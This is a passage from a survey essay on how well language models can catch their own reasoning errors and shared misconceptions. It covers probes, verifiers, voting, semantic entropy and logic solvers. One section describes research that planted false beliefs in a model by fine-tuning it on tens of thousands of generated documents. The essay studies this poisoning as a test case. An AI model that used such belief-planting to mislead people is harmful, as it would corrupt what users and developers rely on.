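Average accuracy on four sets of maths and science problems rose by 0.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model and the version of the method. Much of this gain came from the first stage of training, which involves no self-correction. The gain over models that had only that kind of training was 0.1 to 2.3 points. Training also requires someone to know which steps are wrong, although the model later works alone.

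Making corrections more likely does not always make a model use them. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) audited on-policy self-distillation, a method in which a student model writes a solution and a frozen copy of the same model acts as its teacher. The teacher also sees a worked solution, and at every token of the student's text it computes next-token probabilities for the student to imitate. If the teacher could use the worked solution to spot the student's errors, the student might learn to spot them too.

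The teacher was much better at recovering from errors than at detecting them. For each of three Qwen3 models, Qiu and Agarwal cut off 50 traces just after a verified error and had the teacher continue them in thinking mode. It recovered 48.5% to 66.0% of the time without the worked solution and 74.5% to 88.5% with it. They also asked the teacher whether partial traces were correct so far. Even with the worked solution, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of those that contained an error. It may often recover by solving the problem again without identifying the error.

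In a pilot with the 4B and 8B models, students trained on verified corrections in place of 25%, 50% or 100% of the usual updates. Students that trained on more corrections assigned higher probability to corrections on new problems. But when they had to continue from an error on their own, all three versions scored below ordinary self-distillation. This recovery test is weak evidence, because it used only 25 and 20 questions, and the untrained models already answered 86% to 92% of them correctly. Replacing every update also reduced accuracy on competition maths, by 7.25 points for the 4B model and 2.42 for the 8B model.

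Training can raise the average probability of a correction's tokens without making the model more likely to start one. Take a 100-token correction whose first token has a probability of 0.001 and whose other tokens have 0.8 each. If training raises the others to 0.9, the average loss per token falls from 0.29 to 0.17, but the model still begins the correction only once in a thousand attempts. This would fit both the pilot's results and the effect of "Wait", which supplies the first token. Qiu and Agarwal don't test this explanation.

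### Asking the model whether an answer is right

A more direct way to check for errors is to show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is right, and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with showing that models can estimate the probability that their own answers are correct. The 2026 paper's experiments show that the word a model writes can leave out much of this information.

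In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B judged whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, followed from its premises. It answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet its preference for "yes" over "no" was usually stronger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. Counting only a strong preference as "yes" raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

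Some failures to notice errors may therefore come from a badly placed cut-off. Qiu and Agarwal counted the teacher's written verdicts, but the underlying probabilities might have separated sound traces from flawed ones better.

But the logic test is easier than judging one's own reasoning. In 527 of the 600 main invalid conclusions, the only change was adding or removing a negation. None of them was a mistake that the tested model had made. Villuri and colleagues also asked about the end point of a path through a grid. When the path was too long for the model to follow without writing out its steps, the model hadn't computed the answer, so its preference for "yes" had an AUROC of only 0.54.

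### Reading correctness from hidden states

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is correct. A probe might detect an error even when nothing in the model's output indicates it.

On the logic problems, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 with Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 0.89 for the yes-or-no probabilities. With the 8B model, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.008. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of this supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. When models write their own answers instead of judging given ones, ten simple features of the answer's text predict correctness at least as well as the probes.

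The advantage is also small for long reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, had answered hard maths problems correctly. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 on new problems. A classifier using only text features, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. These comparisons pool traces from different problems, so the scores of both methods may partly reflect how hard the problems were.

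Subhnil and colleagues also examined what kinds of failure the probe misses. They sampled up to 16 continuations from many points in each wrong trace and checked how many reached the correct answer. If $V_t$ is the chance of success from step $t$, the best chance still ahead is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

A trace becomes unrecoverable at the first step where $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. More than half of the wrong traces were already unrecoverable before the model had written anything. These problems were too hard for the model, and going back to an earlier step would rarely have helped. Other traces became unrecoverable partway through, and a smaller group never did.

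For the 8B model, the probe rated 81% of the traces that became unrecoverable partway through as more likely right than wrong. The share was almost the same for traces on problems that were too hard from the start, but 47% for wrong traces that remained recoverable to the end. After a trace goes wrong at one step, the rest of it may look much like sound reasoning.

Probes were no better at finding that step. Unrecoverable steps tend to come late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared each probe with a rule that predicts a late step from the length of the trace alone. No single probe beat the rule. For the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat it in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes did beat it, but only in one of two training variants. Finding the step is difficult partly because the definition of $V_t^*$ depends on steps after the one the probe is reading.

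### Tracing the computation behind a step

Finding errors is easier when each step is simple and someone has labelled it right or wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that looks at how the model computed a step as well as the state it ended in. The researchers replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders, which imitate the original parts but use only a few active features at a time, many of which people can interpret. For every step, they traced which features influenced other features and the output. They then trained the classifier on properties of the resulting graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

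The table shows how well different scores separated correct steps from incorrect ones, measured by AUROC. The energy score uses the model's raw outputs before they are converted into probabilities.

| Score | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Energy | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Graph classifier | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

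The first row gives some of the evidence on step validity that the studies of final answers lacked. A step's perplexity was a weak indicator of whether the step was correct, even in plain arithmetic. But the figures pool steps from different problems and positions, so they don't show whether a model assigns a higher likelihood to a valid step than to an invalid one at the same point.

The graph classifier did best on all three tasks, but to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would also have to flag 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. It also transferred poorly between tasks. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.57 after training on arithmetic and 0.44, worse than chance, after training on Boolean logic. Training on all three tasks together brought it back to 0.71. Errors in different kinds of reasoning apparently leave different traces in the computation, so a classifier needs labelled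 errors of the kind it is supposed to find.

In one case, Zhao and colleagues also used the graph to correct an error. The model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98. They found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and got the correct answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These are single demonstrations, and they consider the method too resource-intensive for practical use.

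### Revising a trace by raising its likelihood

Another approach revises the whole trace towards one to which the model assigns a higher likelihood, without first noticing or locating a mistake. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning*, built a small model to do this. One part turns random numbers $z_0$ into a set of vectors $z$, which act as a plan for the solution. Another part writes the text, guided by $z$. This second part can look back only 64 tokens, so the plan has to contain any information needed over a longer distance.

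To answer a question, the model works as follows:

1. Adjust $z_0$ so that the resulting plan makes the question itself likely.
2. Write a trace from this plan.
3. Adjust $z_0$ again so that the plan makes the question and the new trace likely.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 30 rounds.
5. Keep the trace with the highest likelihood and return its answer.

The adjustments use gradient steps on a distribution $q$ over possible values of $z_0$. They maximise

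$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_0)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big)$$

where $x$ is the text to be explained. The first term rewards plans that make the text likely. The second penalises values of $z_0$ that would be unusual as random draws, which keeps the plan close to those the model saw in training.

The 200-million-parameter model solved 25.9% of GSM8K problems in a single pass and 31.5% with 30 rounds. It gained 4.1 and 5.0 points on two other sets of arithmetic problems. But the 30 rounds also produce 30 traces to choose from, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from revision and how much from selection.

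Nothing in the loop checks whether a trace is correct. Step 3 fits the plan to whatever the model has just written, so a wrong trace pulls the plan towards the error. As Kong and colleagues acknowledge, the procedure can improve answers only if the model assigns higher likelihood to sound reasoning than to unsound reasoning. They trained on 385,000 examples with near-expert solutions, and they expect likelihood to be a weaker guide when the training data is uncurated, because common errors and misconceptions can also be likely. If most training solutions to some type of problem shared one mistake, the final step would tend to select a trace with that mistake even when one of the 30 traces avoided it.

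A model can also revise its answer during an ordinary forward computation, without writing any words. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its hidden state through the same layers many times before answering. They recorded its preferred answer after each of 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions. When asked what kind of animal a starfish is, the model first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm". It changed its preferred answer in 32% of cases, and 72% of those changes were away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. More computation can override a superficial association, but only 52% of the changes led to the correct answer.

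### True, or commonly said?

These methods would help against errors from the training data only if they could distinguish claims that are true from claims that are merely repeated often. Researchers usually train truth probes on simple statements, such as which city is in which country. The true statements in these sets appear often in print and the false ones hardly appear at all, so a high score doesn't show whether a probe detects truth or familiarity.

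Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief. They scored claims that people once accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an ether. On a scale from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one, these claims scored 0.43 after Llama 3.3 70B was trained to play historical figures. The training added only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it. That is higher than expected for plainly false statements. The claims' frequency in old texts might explain it, but so might their topics, which differ from those of the statements used to set the scale.

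A probe's reading can also change with the conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer the model kept. Such a probe offers little independent evidence against an answer the model has settled on.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which deliberately made false claims common in a model's training data. For each claim, the researchers generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including mock news articles and textbooks, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them together with ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. After fine-tuning, standard truth probes generally classified the false claims as true and the correct versions as false. The exceptions were mostly claims that contradicted basic science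 or history.

Rereading did not help much either. The models mostly kept to the false claims even after Slocum and colleagues told them that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. The researchers also had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for up to about 1,200 tokens about how reliable its knowledge was, but longer thinking made almost no difference. In one trace, the model mentioned that 350 °F was common advice and still chose 450 °F.

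Asking for criticism did work for some of the least plausible claims. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The false law conflicts with much else the model had learned, so it is easier to detect on a second reading than a wrong baking temperature, which conflicts with very little.

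Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe on examples where a claim's familiarity did not indicate whether it was true. They taught Llama 3.1 8B 20 false and 20 true claims in the same way, added 20 claims it had not been taught, and trained the probe to separate true from false. They tested it on each claim after training it on the other 59. It caught most of the false claims, though perhaps partly because the generated documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do. It missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. These were the most plausible false claims. Popular misconceptions are plausible too, so they may be among the hardest errors for such a probe to find, even when it is trained on correct labels for dozens of other claims.

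## Does agreement among samples or models reveal a shared error?

A developer can check an answer by sampling the same question many times and comparing the results. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting for reasoning, on the grounds that a complex problem usually has several routes to the right answer. The method also depends on wrong answers rarely agreeing with each other. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), incorrect reasoning paths are likely to be diverse and to lead to random errors.

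A vote adds up all the traces that end in the same answer, so it can succeed even when the likeliest single trace is wrong, as in the egg example. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting among 40 samples raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

### When more votes make things worse

Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.4. The table shows how often the right answer wins the vote when all the wrong samples agree, and when they are spread evenly over 30 answers.

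| Samples | One shared wrong answer | 30 different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 11 | 25% | 93% |
| 101 | 2% | over 99.9% |

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves the general result. If the right answer has probability $p_1$ and some wrong answer has a higher probability $p_k$, then

$$\Pr(\text{the vote is right}) \le e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples. With more samples, the vote therefore becomes almost certain to fail. If the right answer is the most probable one, the vote instead becomes almost certain to succeed.

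Majority voting can make a model's answers more repeatable without making them more accurate overall. If a model is right 60% of the time on each question in half of a yes-or-no benchmark and 40% of the time on each of the rest, a single sample per question scores 50% on average. A majority vote among 101 independent samples gets about 98% of the first half right and 2% of the second, so the average score is still 50%.

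*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among a model's samples did not consistently improve accuracy. The paper tested five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters on yes-or-no or true-or-false questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, a vote among 25 samples changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +5.9 points, depending on the model. On 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the change was between −3.1 and +1.6 points. Pooling 125 votes from all five models also gave no consistent gain.

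They call two-answer questions the most favourable setting for voting, but these are arguably the least favourable, because every wrong sample gives the same wrong answer and the wrong votes can't split. They also attribute the success of voting in mathematics to programs that filter out wrong answers. That can't explain the improvement on GSM8K, because majority voting uses no such program.

Errors can coincide even in mathematics, where an answer can be almost any number. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from the MATH dataset. On problems where the most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong samples, depending on the model. On AIME problems, the range was 20% to 63%. These figures overstate how concentrated errors usually are, because a wrong answer is more likely to be the most common when errors concentrate on it.

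### Semantic entropy

If the danger lies in trusting an answer that the model has made up on the spot, the spread of the samples can serve as a warning. For answers in free text, someone first has to decide which samples agree. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and put two in the same group if each entails the other, which another model checks. They then compute the entropy over the groups:

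$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid q)\,\log P(c \mid q)$$

where $P(c \mid q)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group takes their place. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. In one of their examples, Llama 2 described three unrelated functions of the protein STARD10, none of them correct, so the entropy was high. Asked which country has fado as its national music, it answered Portugal every time.

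Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, reached 0.691. The grouping sometimes fails, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and raised a false alarm. Semantic entropy gives one number per question, so these results compare different questions. A developer can use it to flag questions the model may get wrong, but not to choose among the answers to a single question.

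The formula also doesn't depend on which group of answers is right. The entropy is 0.33 if 90% of the samples give the correct answer and 10% give a single wrong one, or the reverse. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim only to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. They explicitly exclude consistent errors learned from training data, such as common misconceptions. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would raise the entropy, but a misconception that the model repeats every time would leave it at zero.

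### How often different models make the same mistake

A second model might not share the first one's mistake, but when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two leaderboards. For 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among three wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

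Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict even if they err independently, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two models independently choose among three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, they agree 53.5% of the time. The measured rates therefore don't prove that the models learned the errors from the same source, though coinciding errors affect a vote the same way whatever their cause.

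Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 points more often than otherwise similar pairs. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted increase was about 13.5 points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

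$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, computed from the probabilities the models assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. $\kappa_p$ is 0 when the models agree no more than chance predicts. For two models that are right 70% of the time on four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2/3 = 0.52$. If their observed agreement is 0.64, $\kappa_p$ is 0.25. Among 130 models, $\kappa_p$ rose with accuracy, even though Goel and colleagues compared each model only with similarly accurate ones from other developers.

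Part of this trend may come from faulty tests. As models become more accurate, mistakes in the answer key make up a larger share of their apparent errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and some of the agreement came from flawed questions.

When models share errors, a majority of them can vote for a wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. That comparison is a little unfair to voting, since finding the best model requires questions with known answers. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone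 weren't enough to tell which model was right when they disagreed.

When errors are correlated, extra models also count for less than their number suggests. If the errors of $n$ equally reliable models have an average correlation $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models that judged other models' answers, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier judges they tested, including judges from different providers.

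Different models can still help when their errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across models to choose among 12 candidate answers from Qwen3-235B. This scored 0.5 to 20 points higher than majority voting on all seven benchmarks, which the paper attributes to different models' errors being less correlated. It also finds that shared errors limit how low the jury's error rate can go.

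Letting models discuss a question before they vote can increase their shared errors, because they may adopt each other's mistakes. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, confidently agreed on false claims when they exchanged views.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a rule that can sometimes recover the truth from a crowd that is mostly wrong. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more common than respondents predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg.

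Suppose 60% say yes. They don't know of the mistake, so they expect 85% of people to agree with them. The 40% who say no know that the mistake is common and predict 60%. The average prediction for yes is

$$0.6 \times 85\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 75\%$$

Yes is therefore 15 points less popular than predicted. No gets 40% against a prediction of 25%, so the rule picks no.

People's predictions of each other's votes provide information that the votes alone lack, about how people would vote if the truth were different. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) compares the actual votes with those hypothetical ones. If Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, perhaps 90% would say yes. Since it isn't, 60% do. Respondents who are unsure which case they are in predict something between 60% and 90%, so the actual share for yes falls below the average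 prediction. If Philadelphia were the capital, the share would be above it.

The rule fails if the informed minority doesn't expect the mistake. Suppose the 60% who wrongly say yes predict that 65% of people will say yes, while the 40% who say no assume that most people know the answer and predict 30%. The average prediction is then 51%. Yes is more popular than predicted, so the rule selects the wrong answer.

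Samples from a single language model contain no informed minority. Someone who knows about Harrisburg has information that the others lack, but samples with right and wrong answers all come from the same model. If the model accurately predicts how often it gives each answer, the predicted and actual shares are equal, so no answer is more popular than predicted and the rule cannot select one. Different models could in principle supply an informed minority, if the better-informed ones can also predict what the others get wrong.

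### Tests of the rule with language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked each model what percentage of language models would answer yes. For single models on BoolQ and HLE, the rule's accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below majority voting to 5.2 points above it. The tests were so small that these differences amount to at most about two questions either way, so it is unclear whether the rule helps or hurts.

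The paper reports that, with all five models together, doing the opposite of the rule was right on 80% of the HLE questions, and concludes that the signal there points away from the truth. But the models were wrong on most of these questions. GPT-OSS-120B's majority answer was right only 8.7% of the time, so on two-answer questions its opposite was right about 91% of the time. Reversing almost any rule that follows these models' answers would have looked good. The paper also contradicts itself, since an appendix reports that the rule gave large gains on HLE.

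In a larger test, Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* had four models judge 871 code-review items, then applied the surprisingly popular rule and several versions of a related method that also uses predictions about other voters. All of these methods were about one point less accurate than majority voting, but they reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21% to 32%.

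Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the predictions from data instead of asking for them. They measure how often models give the same answers across many questions and use that to estimate how one model will answer given another's response. They prove that, in this setting, the average advantage the surprisingly popular rule gives the right answer is no larger than the one majority voting gives it. They attribute this to language models having less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in people.

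The way they estimate the predictions may matter more. Take a question with two possible answers and a group of equally accurate models that agree with each other 68% of the time across the whole dataset. If 60% of them give one answer to this question, the prediction for that answer is

$$0.6 \times 0.68 + 0.4 \times 0.32 = 53.6\%$$

Any majority answer is more popular than predicted, because the average prediction always lies between 50% and the actual share. Agreement rates from the whole dataset don't show that many models get this particular question wrong, so the rule can never overturn the vote.

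Ai and colleagues propose an alternative called Inverse Surprising Popularity, which also uses patterns of agreement between models. They report that their methods consistently beat majority voting on MMLU, a set of preference comparisons and maternal health data. Some of these methods use these patterns to estimate each model's accuracy and give better models more weight. When errors are independent and there are two possible answers, the best weight for a model with accuracy $x$ is $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$. A model that is right 90% of the time then outvotes five that are right 60% of the time. This can keep weaker models from outvoting a stronger one, but it doesn't help if the stronger one makes the same mistake. Their main analysis assumes that the models' responses are independent given the right answer, which rules out a misconception that many of them share on a question, though an extension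 drops this assumption.

### Labels that predict one another

All these methods look at one question at a time or count how often models agree. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead ask whether a model's judgments about many claims fit together. Each claim $x_i$ gets a label $y_i$, such as true or false. For a set $D$ of labelled claims, mutual predictability is

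$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

To compute the score, Wen and colleagues hide one label at a time and measure the probability the model assigns to it when the prompt contains the other labelled claims. The score is high when all the labels seem to follow one concept. Labelling every claim true would also score well, so they subtract a penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both marked true.

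Their algorithm starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total score rises, and occasionally if it falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

On TruthfulQA, a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters reached 90.9% accuracy this way, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels. This is the strongest evidence for an internal signal on misconceptions. A model that often repeats a misconception can evidently still label it as false. This may be because the labels are evidence of what kind of author wrote the prompt. In the earlier example of careful and careless authors, a prompt full of correctly labelled claims would suggest a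 careful author, which would raise the right answer's probability from about 36% towards 95%.

Some of the score may come from Llama having seen TruthfulQA in training. The benchmark had been public for years, and Wen and colleagues can't check whether the training data contained it. Clues in the wording of the benchmark's answers may also have raised the score, though they probably can't explain one this high on their own.

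A coherent set of falsehoods could pass the test, because the score doesn't measure truth. For example, labels could mark a claim as true whenever most people believe it. Such labels follow one concept, and they need not mark two different answers to the same question as true. If the model can infer each of 100 such labels with probability 0.95, their mutual predictability is −5.1. If it can infer each correct label with probability 0.90, the correct set scores lower, at −10.5. The same applies to solutions marked by one of Krestnikov's false rules, if the model has learned that rule better than the correct one.

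Wen and colleagues show that the method finds only concepts already prominent in the model. When they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing. It would therefore probably not find an arbitrary set of falsehoods, but it might find a popular one. They also started the search with only wrong labels, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell moderately. This shows that the search can recover from a few bad labels when the correct ones are more predictable to the model overall, but not what happens when the false ones are more predictable.

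A single misconception among many correct labels is even harder to detect. If careful authors repeat it too, the model will predict the label "true" for it even when every other label is right, and the contradiction check won't flag it. Researchers could test this directly on the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents, by mixing the planted claims with ordinary ones and seeing which the search marks as true. As with rereading, the false law of gravity would probably be easier to catch than the wrong baking temperature, provided the set also contained enough ordinary physics.

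## Which checks still work when the training data is wrong?

A model that has learned a popular mistake tends to approve it when it rereads its work and to repeat it in most of its samples, and other models often make it too. A check helps only if it rejects that mistake more often than it rejects correct work. Suppose a model produces 100 reasoning traces for a question, of which 40 are right and 60 are wrong. If a check passes 90% of the right traces and 20% of the wrong ones, 36 right and 12 wrong traces pass, so a trace that passes is right 75% of the time. If the check usually accepts the same mistake and passes 90% of both kinds, 36 right and 54 wrong traces pass, so a trace that passes is right 40% of the time, the same as before the check.

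In general, a pass multiplies the odds of being right by the ratio of the two pass rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The last factor is 4.5 for the first check and 1 for the second. Adding a check with the same pass rates as the first but unrelated errors would multiply the odds by 4.5 again and raise the chance of being right to 93%. Adding one that passes exactly the same wrong traces as the first would add nothing.

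A check's average score can hide a shared error. Suppose a check passes 90% of correct traces, 5% of ordinary mistakes and 90% of popular misconceptions. On a test set where misconceptions make up a tenth of the errors, it passes only 13.5% of the wrong traces, which looks better than the 20% above. But on a question where the model's main error is a misconception, a pass is almost no evidence that the trace is correct, because the check passes correct and wrong traces at nearly the same rate.

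### Running the calculation

A calculator gives 6 × 8 = 48 no matter how many texts contain 46 as the answer. It would also expose Krestnikov's false rule, $a(b+c) = ab + c$, if someone substituted $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 4$, because the left side is then 14 and the right side is 10. It would also catch the egg trace with two cancelling errors, which would pass a comparison of final answers.

A calculator can check arithmetic but not whether a calculation fits the question. In the problem that Misra and colleagues corrupted, the faulty solution used 8 students instead of 6 and continued with 8 × 2 = 16. The multiplication is correct, so checking it with a calculator would not reveal the error.

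Running a program shows what it does, whether or not similar code is common in the training data. Checking that the result is correct usually requires tests, and the tests can contain the same mistake as the program. For example, 1900 was not a leap year, but many people believe that every year divisible by 4 is one. A model that has learned this rule may write a calendar program that treats 1900 as a leap year, along with a test that counts this as correct. The program would pass that test but fail one based on a published calendar.

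### Checking each step with a logic solver

Many reasoning steps involve no arithmetic, but a logic solver can still check whether their conclusions follow from the stated premises. It uses fixed rules that don't come from a language model's training data. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang et al., 2026) applies a solver to each step while the model is still writing its reasoning trace.

Their prompt makes the model divide each step into the premises it uses, any background knowledge (such as that a father is a parent) and a conclusion. The system then works as follows:

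1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translates the step into SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers. If the result is malformed, it tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
2. A solver called Z3 adds the opposite of the conclusion to the premises and background knowledge. If these statements cannot all be true together, the conclusion follows.
3. The step gets a solver score of 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the premises imply the opposite or every translation was malformed. It gets partial credit if Z3 can't decide.
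4. The step also gets a premise score of 1 or 0. To score 1, its premises must come from the question's given facts, its background knowledge must be acceptable, and the statements must not contradict one another.
5. The system combines the two scores. If the result is at least 0.8 and the average over all steps so far is at least 0.5, the step stays. Otherwise the model receives a short description of the failure and rewrites the trace from that step.

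The combined score is

$$\text{score} = \lambda\, R_{\text{premises}} + (1-\lambda)\, R_{\text{solver}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the premise score. Step 4 has to rule out contradictions because any conclusion at all follows from contradictory premises.

One of the test sets, ProntoQA, uses invented words so that models can't rely on what they know about the world. For example, the premises might be that Sally is a yumpus and that every yumpus is a zumpus. To test the conclusion that Sally is a zumpus, Z3 adds the statement that she is not one and finds a contradiction, so the step passes. The conclusion that Sally is not bitter would get only partial credit, because the premises neither prove nor contradict it.

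Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight benchmarks, including logic puzzles, science questions and tax law. The table compares ordinary reasoning with LogicTrack, in per cent.

| Model | Right answers, ordinary | Right answers, LogicTrack | Right with every step verified, ordinary | Right with every step verified, LogicTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
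| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5 | 70.4 | 26.1 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 56.8 | 9.2 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6 | 52.8 | 18.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3 | 70.6 | 16.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.0 | 75.1 | 23.8 | 41.4 |

The last two columns show the larger gains, but the solver that guides the rewriting also determines which steps count as verified. Answer accuracy is a more independent measure, and it rose by less than 5 points for every model except GPT-4o-mini. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts, because Hu and colleagues compared LogicTrack with ordinary single traces and not with another method that makes several attempts.

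On some benchmarks, the share of steps that passed verification and the accuracy of the answers moved in opposite directions. On QASC, a set of science questions, the share of Llama's steps that failed verification fell from 44.7% to 16.3%, but its accuracy also fell, from 84.9% to 75.3%.

Hu and colleagues also tested the two scores separately on the tax-law questions. The premise score alone raised accuracy by 10.7 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11.0 for Llama, and the solver score alone raised it by 12.9 and 9.6. The premise score comes from GPT-4o-mini, which judges the background knowledge and its consistency with the given facts, so a language model's judgment improved accuracy about as much as the solver did. The solver's distinct contribution was to increase the number of verified steps.

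LogicTrack also lets some failed steps through. If two rewrites fail, the best-scoring version stays in the trace so that the model can continue.

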